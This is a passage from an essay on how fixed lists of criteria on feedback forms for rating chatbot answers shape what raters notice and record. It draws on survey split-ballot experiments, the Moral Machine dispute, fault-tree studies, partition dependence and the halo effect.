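Whether developers are wrong to choose the list depends on what they want from raters. Coyne distinguishes three accounts of what they want, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. He doesn't work out what each implies for fixed lists, but the implications are fairly clear.

In **extension**, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at, and the designers may overrule them whenever they disagree. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", and they chose contractors partly for agreeing with the researchers' own labels. On this account a fixed list is appropriate, because the designers use it to tell raters what to look for. Anything left off the list is something the designers decided not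 to count. But the list can still fail by the designers' own standards. Criteria drift suggests that they would have added some criteria if they had read the outputs themselves, so even here they have a reason to find out what raters noticed.

When raters provide **evidence**, they tell the designers something the designers don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a joke offensive. Coyne reads Sparrow's rule judgements this way, because a rater can be right or wrong about whether an answer offers financial advice. A fixed list does little harm to evidence about one listed criterion, but it causes problems when developers treat the listed scores as evidence of which answer people think is better.

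Suppose, for simplicity, that a rater's opinion of an answer is the sum of L, her score for everything on the list, and U, her score for everything off it. Answer A is thorough but condescending, with L = 4.5 and U = −1. Answer B is a little less thorough but civil, with L = 4 and U = 0. She prefers B by 4 to 3.5, but the form records a win for A by 4.5 to 4. Hiring more raters who share her view won't help, because a larger sample reduces random error but the form still leaves out U for every rater.

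When raters serve as an **authority**, they have a right to decide because of who they are, not because they are likely to be correct. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". For this to work, they must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the designers must agree to be bound by their decisions. A fixed list limits the raters' say, much as a parliament has less power if it can vote only on motions that others have written. Coyne accepts that designers select the values even in this case, and replies that they can avoid interfering once the process is running. That protects the raters' votes, but the designers have still set the agenda. A variant, Collective Constitutional AI, goes further by having a representative outside group choose the principles that an AI judge applies.

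Developers can also collect feedback without a fixed list of criteria. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries ranked answers by their own preferences and were told to ignore what "the company or others might value". These instructions rule out using the raters to extend the developers' own judgment. But the raters have authority only if the developers also commit to following the results.

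Coyne thinks different subjects call for different accounts. He recommends evidence for factual accuracy and for what a community finds offensive, authority for political controversies, and mostly extension for style, because companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk. It is unclear which account fits the condescending bread answer. The company may leave condescension off the form if it is a matter of style, but ought to find out what users think if it is an offence to the user. Coyne would have developers split rating into separate dimensions and collect each differently, but someone must then decide what the dimensions are, so his remedy also requires a list.

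He also warns of what he calls "responsibility laundering". A company might say that a model reflects the judgement of independent raters when its own staff controlled much of the process. By the same reasoning, a company that wrote the list can't hold the people who filled it in solely responsible for the results.

### Two objections

All measurement leaves something out, and most omissions from a feedback form are as harmless as a thermometer's omission of humidity. The argument isn't trivial, though, because it concerns omissions that would change which answer wins, where reasonable people would want the missing consideration to count. Gur-Arieh and colleagues grant that people and institutions also settle ambiguous terms all the time. But they argue that a court or a medical body usually has identifiable authors, gives its reasons and allows challenges, while a language model applies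 its interpretation to huge numbers of cases without any of these safeguards. Similar safeguards would make a list of criteria easier to defend, but the list would still be a choice of values.

The other objection is that a list is more transparent than asking raters simply to pick the better answer. A rater's pick doesn't show what she valued, and even the developers may not know. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that many developers leave the criteria vague and let the reward model learn them implicitly from raters' choices. It suggests clear criteria for judging citations as one way to discourage unwanted rating habits.

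This objection is largely right. People can criticise a published criterion, and the developer can correct it. But a published list doesn't show what was left out, and giving raters the same list can make them appear to agree more than they do, as it did with the AI judges who received the same five headings. Developers can reduce the first problem by publishing what they left out and why, as Sparrow's developers did with doxing. Readers who think a chatbot should have a rule against revealing people's private details can then see that Sparrow had none, and dispute the reason.

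## What happens to opinions that a questionnaire does not list?

A published list of criteria doesn't show how many raters would have raised something else. Survey researchers can measure this with a split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of the respondents get different versions of a question. One half might choose from a list of answers (a closed question), while the other half answers in their own words (an open question). Because the halves are random, a large difference between their answers must come from the question.

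Such an experiment usually can't establish which version is right. As Kalton and Schuman (1982) explain in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, researchers can in principle check a reported fact, such as whether someone voted, against another source, but there is no outside record of what a person thinks. A gap between the two versions is therefore evidence that the list affects people's answers, but not by itself that the list is at fault.

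### How a list redirects answers

Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment, published by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser in 1979, on what people want from work. The open version of the question ended "What would you most prefer in a job?" In the closed version, people chose from a card with five answers: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment.

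When people were shown a card listing five things they might want in a job, 99% chose one of the five. Nearly 60% of the answers given without the card fitted none of them. Many people wanted a job they found satisfying or liked (17.0%), pleasant or enjoyable work (15.4%) or good working conditions (14.9%).

The results also suggest which options those people chose when they had the card. The shares for income and job security were almost the same in both versions. But 59.1% picked accomplishment from the card, while only 21.3% gave a comparable answer in their own words. For advancement, the figures were 17.2% and 1.8%. Together, these two options were about 53 percentage points higher with the card, so most of the people whose own answer was missing from it probably chose one of them. Anyone who saw only the closed results would have concluded that most people care above all about accomplishment,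 and would have had little reason to doubt it, because 99% of respondents found an answer on the card.

Schuman and Presser tested whether the list was just a bad one by building a new list from the open answers and running the experiment twice more. The new list was better, but it still covered only 58% of the open answers, and the shares for the five answers common to both versions still differed.

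The card also affected comparisons between groups. Men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement from the card, but the open answers showed no such difference. In the two later experiments, better-educated people were less likely to choose job security from the list, while the open answers showed no clear pattern. A developer who compares groups of raters could likewise mistake an effect of the form for a difference between, say, younger and older users.

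Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives a more recent example. A poll after the 2008 US presidential election asked people which one issue had mattered most to their vote. When interviewers read out five issues, 58% chose the economy, but only 35% named it without a list. Of the people who heard the list, 8% gave an issue that wasn't on it, compared with 43% of those who didn't hear it.

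A questionnaire can also miss an opinion that its list covers only under a broader name. In January 2002, Pew asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic policy or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism" for the other half, 33% chose domestic policy and 52% chose the war on terrorism. Some people may have thought of terrorism as a domestic matter, and others probably cared about the war on terrorism but not about foreign policy in general. Broad criteria on a feedback form can miss opinions in the same way. "Overall helpfulness" may officially include tone, but a rater who dislikes an answer's tone won't necessarily think of the answer as unhelpful.

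### Answers that people give only when they see them

Schuman and Scott (1987) found that answers people rarely gave to an open question became common once the researchers listed them as options. A recent change to the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972, lets researchers examine this effect more closely.

For decades, the survey's interviewers read out the main answers to a question and had a separate code for people who volunteered something else, such as "it depends". A web page has no interviewer, so it must either display the extra answer or leave it out. *The Effect of Question Presentation in Web-based Surveys* (Sparkman, Wells and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which the survey randomly assigned web respondents to a version with the extra answers or one without them. The experiment covered 19 questions and ran in 2021, with 3,561 web respondents,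 and in 2022, with 1,636. The table compares the displayed answers with the same answers volunteered to an interviewer.

| Question | Extra answer | Volunteered, 2018 | Volunteered, 2022 | Displayed on the web, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can most people be trusted? | It depends | 4.6% | 9.0% | 37.6% |
| Should marijuana be legal? | No opinion | 6.9% | 6.2% | 17.5% |
| Which statement comes closest to your feelings about the Bible? | Something else | 1.7% | 1.5% | 10.2% |

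Some of these gaps could come from the switch to the web, since people may behave differently with an interviewer. The random comparison among web respondents avoids this problem, and it also found large differences. One question asked whether it is a good idea for older people to share a home with their grown children. In 2022, when the only options were "a good idea" and "a bad idea", 66.9% chose "a good idea". When "it depends" was also an option, 63.9% chose it and 25.5% chose "a good idea". The shorter version left out the most common view, which made it look as if two-thirds of people approved.

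Leaving out an answer does less damage if the people who would have chosen it split between the remaining answers like everyone else. This was true of marijuana legalization, which about three-quarters of those who took a side favored whether or not the screen offered "no opinion". But the split changed when respondents were asked whether most people would take advantage of you or try to be fair. In 2022, "take advantage" led by 56.5% to 43.3% when "it depends" was not offered, and "fair" led by 30.3% to 26.6% when it was. The lead for "fair" is small enough to be chance, but offering "it depends" also helped "fair" in 2021, when its lead grew from about 5 points to about 15. So a developer can't assume that a missing option only adds noise.

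A questionnaire may also leave out "no opinion" as an answer. Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws that hardly anyone would have heard of, and 30% of people gave a view anyway. When the question explicitly offered "no opinion", 10% or fewer gave a view. Likewise, a rater who has to score the completeness of an answer about tax law, and cannot decline, may give a number that reflects no real judgement.

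Some people who chose a displayed answer may not have held that view all along. "It depends" is an easy choice for someone who doesn't want to think hard, and "don't know" can be a way to avoid an awkward question. Men were 2.3 times as likely as women to choose "don't know" about whether men are better suited to politics. If certain kinds of people used the extra answers just to get through the survey, one might expect some demographic group to favor them consistently, but Sparkman and colleagues found none that did. Some people probably chose an extra answer because it matched their real opinion and others because it was convenient, and the experiment can't separate the two.

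Some features of a form matter less. In the same surveys, some people saw questions about abortion together in a grid and others saw them one at a time. None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

### Why "other" seldom repairs a list

An "other" option may not fully make up for an incomplete list. In the closed version of the 2008 election question, people were free to name an issue that the interviewer hadn't read out, but only 8% did. In the open version, 43% named an issue that wasn't on the closed version's list. If the two halves of the sample were alike, roughly four in five people who would have named an unlisted issue chose a listed one instead.

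There are several likely reasons. Choosing "other" takes more effort because the respondent has to think of an answer and put it into words, while an acceptable one is already listed. A list may also suggest to people which answers the researcher considers sensible. Lau and McHenry (2014) note in *Asking Survey Respondents about Reasons for Their Behavior* that reading out options may convey the researcher's own values or preferences. Finally, a box marked "other" helps only a rater who is already thinking about the bread answer's opening remark, whereas a box marked "condescending" can bring it back to mind.

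Displaying a "something else" option clearly does help. In a question about the Bible, the share choosing it was about six times as high on the web, where it was displayed, as among people who had to volunteer it in 2018. But the count shows only that about a tenth of people disliked the three statements on offer. One of them might think the Bible is partly inspired, and another might never have read it. "It depends" was more informative because it stated a position.

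If a questionnaire includes an "other" box, someone has to read and sort what people write in it. Salganik says in *Wiki surveys* that closed questions came to dominate survey research because open answers are complicated and expensive to code, not because closed questions measure opinion better. Even if a developer pays for that work, a low count for "other" is poor evidence that the list is complete, because most people with an unlisted concern may never have ticked it.

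Adding specific options works better. Pew describes pilots that ask open questions, after which researchers put the most common answers on the final list, much as CH-Wang and colleagues did for their checkboxes. Salganik describes wiki surveys, in which respondents can add options for later respondents. However, a pilot can still miss many answers, since the rebuilt job list left out 42% of the open ones.

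### Ticking boxes and answering yes or no

Even an opinion that matches an item on the list can go unrecorded. Some forms, like the highlighting tool, let people tick whatever applies, while others require a yes or no for each item. Survey designers long treated these formats as interchangeable, using tick boxes on paper and the web, and yes-or-no questions on the telephone.

Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006) tested this assumption in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*. They made 16 comparisons in three surveys of students at Washington State University, on subjects from campus food to cuts in the university's budget. Students marked an average of 4.1 items per question when they could tick all that applied and 5.0 when they had to answer yes or no to each item, and the yes-or-no average was higher in all 16 comparisons. On the web, the yes-or-no format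 also took about two and a half times as long to answer.

Two explanations are possible. People may skim a list of boxes and stop once they have ticked a few, or they may say yes too readily when someone asks about each item. The evidence favors skimming:

- Students who took longer than average over the tick boxes marked 5.6 items, against 3.7 for the rest. With yes-or-no questions, taking longer made little difference.
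- Among the faster students, items near the top of a tick-box list usually did better than items near the bottom.
- When the researchers added "neutral" or "don't know" to two yes-or-no questions, the new answer didn't take people away from "yes", as it should have if undecided students had been saying yes to be agreeable.

An empty box is also hard to interpret. Smyth and colleagues list three possible meanings: the item doesn't apply, the person is undecided, or the person overlooked it. A developer who treats an empty "contains repetitions" box as a no has assumed the first meaning.

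Pew repeated the test on a national sample of 4,581 US adults, asking about 12 unpleasant experiences, such as losing a home to foreclosure (Lau and Kennedy, 2019, *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*). Yes-or-no questions produced higher figures than tick boxes for all 12, by an average of 8 percentage points. For example, 52% of people asked yes-or-no questions said that a mechanic or home repairman had overcharged them, compared with 36% of those given tick boxes. Lau and Kennedy consider the higher figures more accurate because people are more likely to keep quiet about a bankruptcy or an addiction than to invent one. This assumption is reasonable, but they had no records to check it against.

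The ranking of the experiences hardly changed, so a developer who wants to know only which fault is most common might manage with tick boxes, at least when the faults are concrete. But the format did affect the ranking in an earlier Pew experiment, which asked 4,867 adults in 2017 which personal traits described them well. The statement "honor and duty are my core values" got 78% in the yes-or-no version and 44% in the tick-box version, where it fell from second place to fourth. With tick boxes, the trait listed first also had an advantage of about 14 points over the trait listed last. Lau and Kennedy suggest that vague attitudes are more sensitive to format than concrete events. "Engaging" and "coherent" look more like traits than events, so tick boxes for such qualities probably deserve particular caution.

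Pew now uses yes-or-no questions online whenever possible. The extra time could be a serious problem for raters, because giving 39 separate answers about every highlighted passage would be exhausting. The yes-or-no format also doesn't let raters record a concern that isn't on the list.

### What open questions miss

Open questions also miss some opinions, because people tend to answer with what comes to mind quickly and what they can put into words. Someone who doesn't mention pay may want a good salary very much but have thought of something else first.

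Lau and McHenry found evidence for this in a survey of 608 entrepreneurs in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. Interviewers asked questions such as why people didn't advertise. For a random third, the interviewer read out possible reasons and took a yes or no for each. The others answered in their own words, and half of them were asked follow-up questions when an answer was unclear. Among people who heard the list, 34% gave more than one reason for not advertising, compared with 18% of those in the follow-up group and 23% of those who answered without follow-up. People who heard the list also gave fewer "other" answers and admitted more often to embarrassing reasons, such as not trusting others or not knowing enough. It is easier to say yes to an embarrassing reason than to bring it up. Similarly, a rater might hesitate to write that an answer bored her but be willing to tick a box for it.

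The researchers made this list carefully, using in-depth interviews with entrepreneurs and earlier work on Ethiopian business, and revised the reasons during testing. The study is good evidence that such a list can help people remember and admit things. But we can't tell from it how many unusual reasons the list missed, because the interviewers sorted the free answers into the same prepared categories and didn't record people's exact words.

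The wording of an open question also limits the answers people give. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, randomly assigned 906 American adults to one of four open questions. Among those asked for the most important problem facing the country today, 49% named the economy or unemployment and 1% named global warming or the environment. Among those asked for the most serious problem the world would face in the future "if nothing is done to stop it", the figures were 10% and 25%. A telephone survey of 1,005 people produced similar results. Although nobody chose from a list, the words "country" and "today" excluded some concerns almost as effectively as a list would. A comment box labelled "What was wrong with this answer?" would similarly discourage remarks about what the answer did well.

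Open answers still contain useful information. Geer (1991) tested experimentally whether they reflect people's important concerns, and reported in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* that, on balance, they do. This is compatible with the global warming result, since people can name a real worry while leaving out an equal one that the question didn't suggest. However, Kalton and Schuman cite indirect evidence from Schuman and Presser that closed questions with a properly constructed list sometimes classify people more accurately than their own words do. For instance, a person who says she wants "satisfaction" from a job may mean what the card called a feeling of accomplishment.

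Schuman and Scott concluded that neither open nor closed questions reliably show even the order in which people rank their concerns. In the job experiment, advancement was the second most popular answer on the card, but hardly anyone mentioned it unprompted. A developer who wants to set weights by asking raters what matters most could therefore get different weights from an open question than from a closed one. Open questions are better for discovering what belongs on a list, and closed questions are better for making sure that everyone considers the same things, but in both cases the count of opinions depends on the form of the question.

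### The Moral Machine

A list with only two answers is the most restrictive kind, and raters use one whenever they must choose the better of two outputs. The best-known dispute about forced choices concerns the Moral Machine, an online survey about driverless cars. Visitors saw pairs of unavoidable accidents and chose who should die. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) reports that 2.3 million people made 40 million such decisions. The Moral Machine researchers used the decisions to estimate how much people cared about nine features of an accident, and reported preferences for sparing the young over the old, women over men, and people of high status over people of low status. Visitors could not answer that a car should ignore age, sex and status.

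Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether adding an answer to a questionnaire would change which lives people wanted a car to save. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions. In the version that required people to choose which group the car should kill and which it should save, 87.7% chose to save women over men. The other version added the option to treat the lives of both groups equally, and 97.9% chose it. Bigman and Gray concluded that the apparent preference for inequality came from the method.

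The Bradley-Terry formula from the first section illustrates how leaving "equal" off a form could give a reward model a strong preference when raters are nearly indifferent. If 87.7% of raters prefer an answer that saves women, the fitted scores of the two answers differ by ln(0.877 / 0.123), or about 1.96, which is a strong preference. Now suppose that the form offers "equal", that 97.9% of raters choose it, and that developers count each of those choices as half a vote for each side, as Christiano and colleagues did with ties. Even if the remaining 2.1% all wanted to save women, that answer would have only 51% of the vote and an advantage of about 0.04.

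Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, accepted in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that visitors could not explicitly ask for equal treatment. But they argued that visitors could have ignored age, for example, and decided each case on its other features. If millions had done so, the estimated preference on age would have been close to zero, but it was not.

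They also objected to the new answer's wording. The first two answers said that the car would kill one group, while the third spoke only of treating lives equally. One could describe the same policy as a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, with 843 people, where the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half of the questions, support for the third answer was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. Some of this drop could be because the second study recruited from a different online panel and only in the United States. Even so, 92.6% of participants in the second study wanted cars to ignore gender.

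Awad and colleagues then presented unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After 13 decisions, visitors could open a page with a slider for each feature, for instance with a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other. The midpoint meant equal treatment, without any words to make it sound good or bad. The responses of 585,531 people supported parts of both arguments:

- **Strong preferences remained strong.** People still favored saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and pedestrians who were crossing legally.
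- **Weak preferences mostly became equal treatment.** The most common position was the midpoint for gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and whether the car should change course.
- **Social status changed.** People's decisions had favored high-status characters, but on the slider they most often chose equal treatment.

Each slider started at an estimate based on the person's earlier decisions, which may have kept answers close to that estimate. So Awad and colleagues also looked separately at the people who had moved each slider, and found a similar pattern.

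The three methods conflict less on gender than they seem to. Most people would save the woman if the two victims were otherwise alike, but most would rather the car ignored gender. The forced choice recorded the direction of people's preference but not how little they wanted to act on it. On age, the methods do conflict, and the wording of the third answer has a large effect on the results.

Paulo and colleagues, who include Bigman, argue that "equal" was ambiguous. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by hitting a man. Choosing at random would give both the same chance of survival. Staying on course would give them unequal chances, but the woman would die because of where she is standing, not because of her gender. Both policies are impartial in that they ignore personal features. But impartiality only rules out certain reasons for a decision, so a programmer still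 needs a rule for what the car should do.

To see which rule people prefer, Paulo and colleagues gave 102 participants nine dilemmas in which the third answer was to stay on course, to choose at random or to alternate between the two kinds of victim. When staying on course was available, 76% chose it, compared with 67% for random choice and 61% for alternating. The table shows support for the third answer in each study.

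| Third answer | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| A specific impartial rule, average of three (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The last study was small, and differences between the samples may explain part of the decline. But the pattern suggests that some people chose "treat both equally" even though they would not accept any of the policies it could mean, at least when a child's life was at stake.

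"Equally good" on a feedback form is ambiguous in a similar way. A rater may choose it because she sees no difference between two answers, because their faults balance out, or because she sees a difference and thinks it shouldn't count. Developers who drop ties from training, as Ouyang and colleagues did, discard all three kinds of judgment. Only the third is a view about which criteria the model should learn, and the form would need a separate option to record it.

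## How does a list change the judgement of the person who reads it?

A rater may dislike the condescending bread answer but find no box on the form for her objection, so it goes unrecorded. But if she reads the form before the answer, she may not object at all. The form lists accuracy, completeness and safety, so she looks for errors, gaps and dangers, and hardly notices the remark that most people learn this as children. Even a comment box wouldn't help then, because she would have no objection to write in it. Survey experiments show that answers change with the list, but the results often don't show whether an opinion went unrecorded or never formed. Psychologists have looked more closely at how a list affects people's thinking.

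Researchers call an arrangement of options that influences a choice "choice architecture". *Naive allocation*, an entry on the website BehavioralEconomics.com, gives the example of a menu that lists fruits and vegetables as separate categories but puts candies and cookies in one. People like to spread their choices across categories, so the menu steers them toward healthier food without removing any options. The headings on a feedback form, the order of its contents and the number of items under each heading can also influence raters, even if the designer gave them little thought.

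### Preferences that people form while answering

A form has more room to influence a rater if she doesn't already have a firm preference. Slovic describes three views of preferences in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In the first, people have preferences and report them with some error. In the second, they know their preferences for certain. In the third, which Slovic thinks fits the evidence best, they often construct a preference while answering.

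Much of that evidence comes from gambling. In one experiment, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, people considered two bets:

- **The safer bet** gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- **The riskier bet** gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

The two bets, one safer and one riskier, are both worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when people named the lowest price they would sell each bet for, about 88% asked more for the riskier one, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer one. If people had consulted a preference they already held, they should have ranked the bets the same way both times.

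Slovic explains the reversals by proposing that people give a feature more weight when it matches the form of the answer. A price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the amount to be won. When researchers replaced some of the cash prizes with prizes such as a cinema pass or a dinner for two, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Economists tried hard to eliminate the reversals, and eventually succeeded in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

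By the same logic, having to count factual errors could make raters care more about countable faults than having to choose the better answer would. This is a guess, since nobody in these experiments rated text. It is also more plausible for some criteria than for others. A rater who has to score how engaging an answer is from 1 to 5 may never have thought about that before and may make up an opinion while filling in the form, whereas a pharmacist who knows that a dose is wrong already has an opinion to report.

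### Omissions that people don't notice

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied what happens when a list leaves out important items. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The study's tree was for a car that won't start, and its branches included the battery, the fuel system, the ignition system and "all other problems". People imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

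People who saw the full tree put about 8 of the 100 cases under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, to which the first group had assigned 39 cases. The second group should therefore have put about 47 cases under "all other problems", but they put only 14 there. They assigned most of the missing cases to the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure for "all other problems" still rose only about half as much as it should have.

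Everyone in the second group saw a catch-all branch, so they had a place to put the missing causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may find it hard to think of causes that aren't listed (availability). They may file an unlisted cause under a listed branch because the boundaries are unclear (ambiguity). Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). Availability was the main reason, and ambiguity also contributed.

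*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a shortened list, though they too failed to adjust completely.

If raters behave similarly, they will think a short form covers more of an answer's quality than it does. Asking them whether the list is complete would then be a weak check, because they have trouble thinking of the criteria it leaves out.

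However, people in the fault-tree experiments had no car to look at, while a rater has the answer on her screen. She may notice an insulting remark even if the form has no criterion for it. The experiments probably apply better to considerations that nothing in the answer brings to mind, such as the neighbour whose tree would die if the user followed the advice about roots.

### Grouping and splitting criteria

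Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people thought a branch more important when it appeared as two branches. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) reports a similar effect for values. People weighed the attributes of possible jobs, and they gave an attribute more total weight when the researchers divided it into more detailed parts.

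The same thing happens when people divide up money. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, call it partition dependence. In one of their studies, graduate students advised a university on how to distribute financial aid across six ranges of family income. Half saw five ranges up to $75,000 and one above it, while the other half saw one range up to $75,000 and five above it. The instructions explained that the ranges were arbitrary.

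Students gave poorer families 95.9% of the money when five of the six income ranges covered those families, but only 47.7% when one did. An even division across the ranges would have given those families 83% and 17%, so the students clearly wanted to favor them, but they also spread money across whatever ranges they saw. In another study, people divided donations among one international charity and four local ones. The international charity got 21% when all five appeared separately, and 55% when the local ones appeared under a shared heading.

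The financial aid result is robust. In *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020) repeated the study with 121 people at Wesleyan University, where there had been demonstrations about financial aid. They expected that strong opinions might weaken the effect, as Fox and colleagues had found in one study. But the figures were almost the same, at 94.7% and 49.4%, and the researchers found no evidence that people who received aid themselves were less affected. In a second experiment, participants saw both sets of ranges, and the last digit of their student number determined which set they filled in. The effect was still clear, even though everyone could see how arbitrary the ranges were.

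Other versions of the effect are less reliable. Fox and colleagues reported that people's choice of candy depended on how it was distributed across bowls. Zax, Bass and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 300 participants and found no clear effect.

This difference matters for feedback forms because most raters score each criterion on its own scale, such as 1 to 5, instead of dividing a fixed number of points among the criteria. The developer who sets the weights has the task most like the one in the financial aid study. Suppose she has 100 points and gives 40 to accuracy, 40 to completeness and 20 to tone. If her form had listed "polite", "warm" and "not condescending" instead of tone, the experiments suggest that she would have given the three more than 20 points in total, without thinking that tone mattered any more.

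Splitting a criterion into several items can also change the weights through arithmetic alone. If accuracy, completeness and tone count equally, tone makes up a third of the total. If tone is then split into three items and all five items count equally, it makes up three fifths. This arithmetic is the same whether a person or an AI judge applies the rubric.

The way a list groups faults could affect raters more if the form asks them to pick one main fault. Xing and colleagues cite a study in which primary care providers read about patients and chose treatments. The providers were less likely to choose the more aggressive treatments when these were grouped together than when each was listed separately. Similarly, raters might pick tone less often from a form with six boxes for factual faults and one for everything to do with tone than from a more even list.

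### What happens when people score qualities separately

Rating by a list of criteria depends on judging each quality without being swayed by the others, which is hard to do. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that when army officers rated their men on qualities such as intelligence, physique and leadership, the ratings for different qualities were far more closely correlated than seemed plausible. He concluded that a general impression of each man influenced every rating. Psychologists now call this the halo effect.

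High correlations alone can't prove a halo effect, since good qualities may really go together. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, avoided this problem by keeping some qualities the same. Students watched one of two interviews with the same instructor, who had a foreign accent. He behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Most who saw the warm version found his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students were generally unaware that their liking for him had affected these ratings.

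On a feedback form, the halo effect could let a quality that isn't on the list affect the ratings for criteria that are. A rater who dislikes the condescending bread answer might sincerely judge it a little less complete than the civil one, although both contain the same information. The training data would then wrongly record her objection as a difference in completeness.

Researchers could use Nisbett and Wilson's method to test whether a halo effect helps explain the close match between correctness and helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2. They would give raters answers that state the same facts in different tones and see whether the correctness scores changed.

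Considering qualities separately may also make the overall judgement worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who only rated the jams agreed moderately well with the experts (a correlation of 0.55). Students who first wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam hardly agreed with them (0.11). The researchers suggest that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words, then change their opinion to fit them.

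A second experiment was more like filling in a feedback form. Students chose among psychology courses using information about each one. Some analysed their reasons, while others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the choices of students who did neither. Rating every attribute seems to have made the courses look more alike, perhaps because each had good and bad attributes.

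Neither experiment shows that raters should trust their first impressions. Jam is a matter of immediate taste, and agreeing with experts is a debatable measure of a good preference. A false date in a fluent answer is easy to miss on a first reading, and a list item about checking dates should help the rater find it. The results are more worrying for tone, humor and style, where a rater may react correctly to something she can't easily name.

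They also give developers a reason to think about the order of questions. If a form asks for criterion scores or written reasons before the overall preference, as PRIMEAPE's does, the preference may already reflect the list. Asking for the preference first would avoid this, though the rater might then choose scores to justify it. Asking first is also of limited help with raters who have used the form many times and already know the criteria.

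### What people forget without a list

The strongest argument for giving raters a list is that people forget what they care about. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to write down everything that mattered to them in a decision, such as the choice of a business school. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of about 30, and marked which ones matched something they had already written.

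| Decision | Students | Objectives ticked | Already written down | Recognised only on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA program | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing an MBA program, executive students | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In each study, the students had failed to write down more than half of the objectives they ticked, including many that were important to them. In the first study, 71% had missed at least one of their own top five objectives, and 10% had missed the most important one. In the second study, the students ranked the objectives after a one-week wait, so that they would be less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. The figures were then 79% and 35%.

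Lack of time or interest doesn't seem to explain the omissions. The students choosing internships were already going through interviews, and they had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through. The true number of omissions may be higher, because students matched their own words to the list loosely. One counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as a match for "helps me make good networking contacts".

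The list may have given the students these objectives instead of reminding them. It is easy to tick "allows me to meet interesting people", and if people construct preferences while answering, some students would come to want it on the spot. A follow-up by Bond and colleagues partly answers this objection. Five days later, the internship students rated each ticked objective from 1 to 9, along with one about mentoring other employees that had never been on the master list. On average, they gave 7.4 to the objectives they had thought of themselves, 6.8 to those they had only recognised, and 2.9 to the mentoring one, so they weren't calling everything important. But they had already ticked the recognised objectives and not the mentoring one, and may have rated the recognised ones highly partly to be consistent with their earlier answers. The ratings also can't show whether the recognised objectives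 would have changed anyone's choice of internship.

Even if some of the ticks were superficial, the omissions are too large and important to dismiss. A rater given a blank page will probably leave out much that she would call important if reminded of it. A list that is too short reminds her of some considerations but may draw her attention away from others.

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), the same researchers looked for ways to help people remember more of their objectives without showing them the whole list. They first asked students why they had missed so many objectives when choosing a poster. Of these students, 49% said they had thought too narrowly, and 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough.

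The researchers then compared three versions of a page on which 158 MBA students wrote their objectives for choosing a program. Students listed an average of 9.2 objectives with only blank lines and 12.7 with five headings, such as "personal costs" and "professional benefits". They listed about 10.5 with four sample objectives, after an adjustment for the samples, which wasn't significantly more than with the blank lines.

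Seeing some examples from a list can even make the rest harder to recall, an effect known as part-list cueing. In this study, three of the four examples concerned reputation or ranking, so they may have done little to make students think of costs or location. Telling people that they had probably missed important objectives and asking for more also worked.

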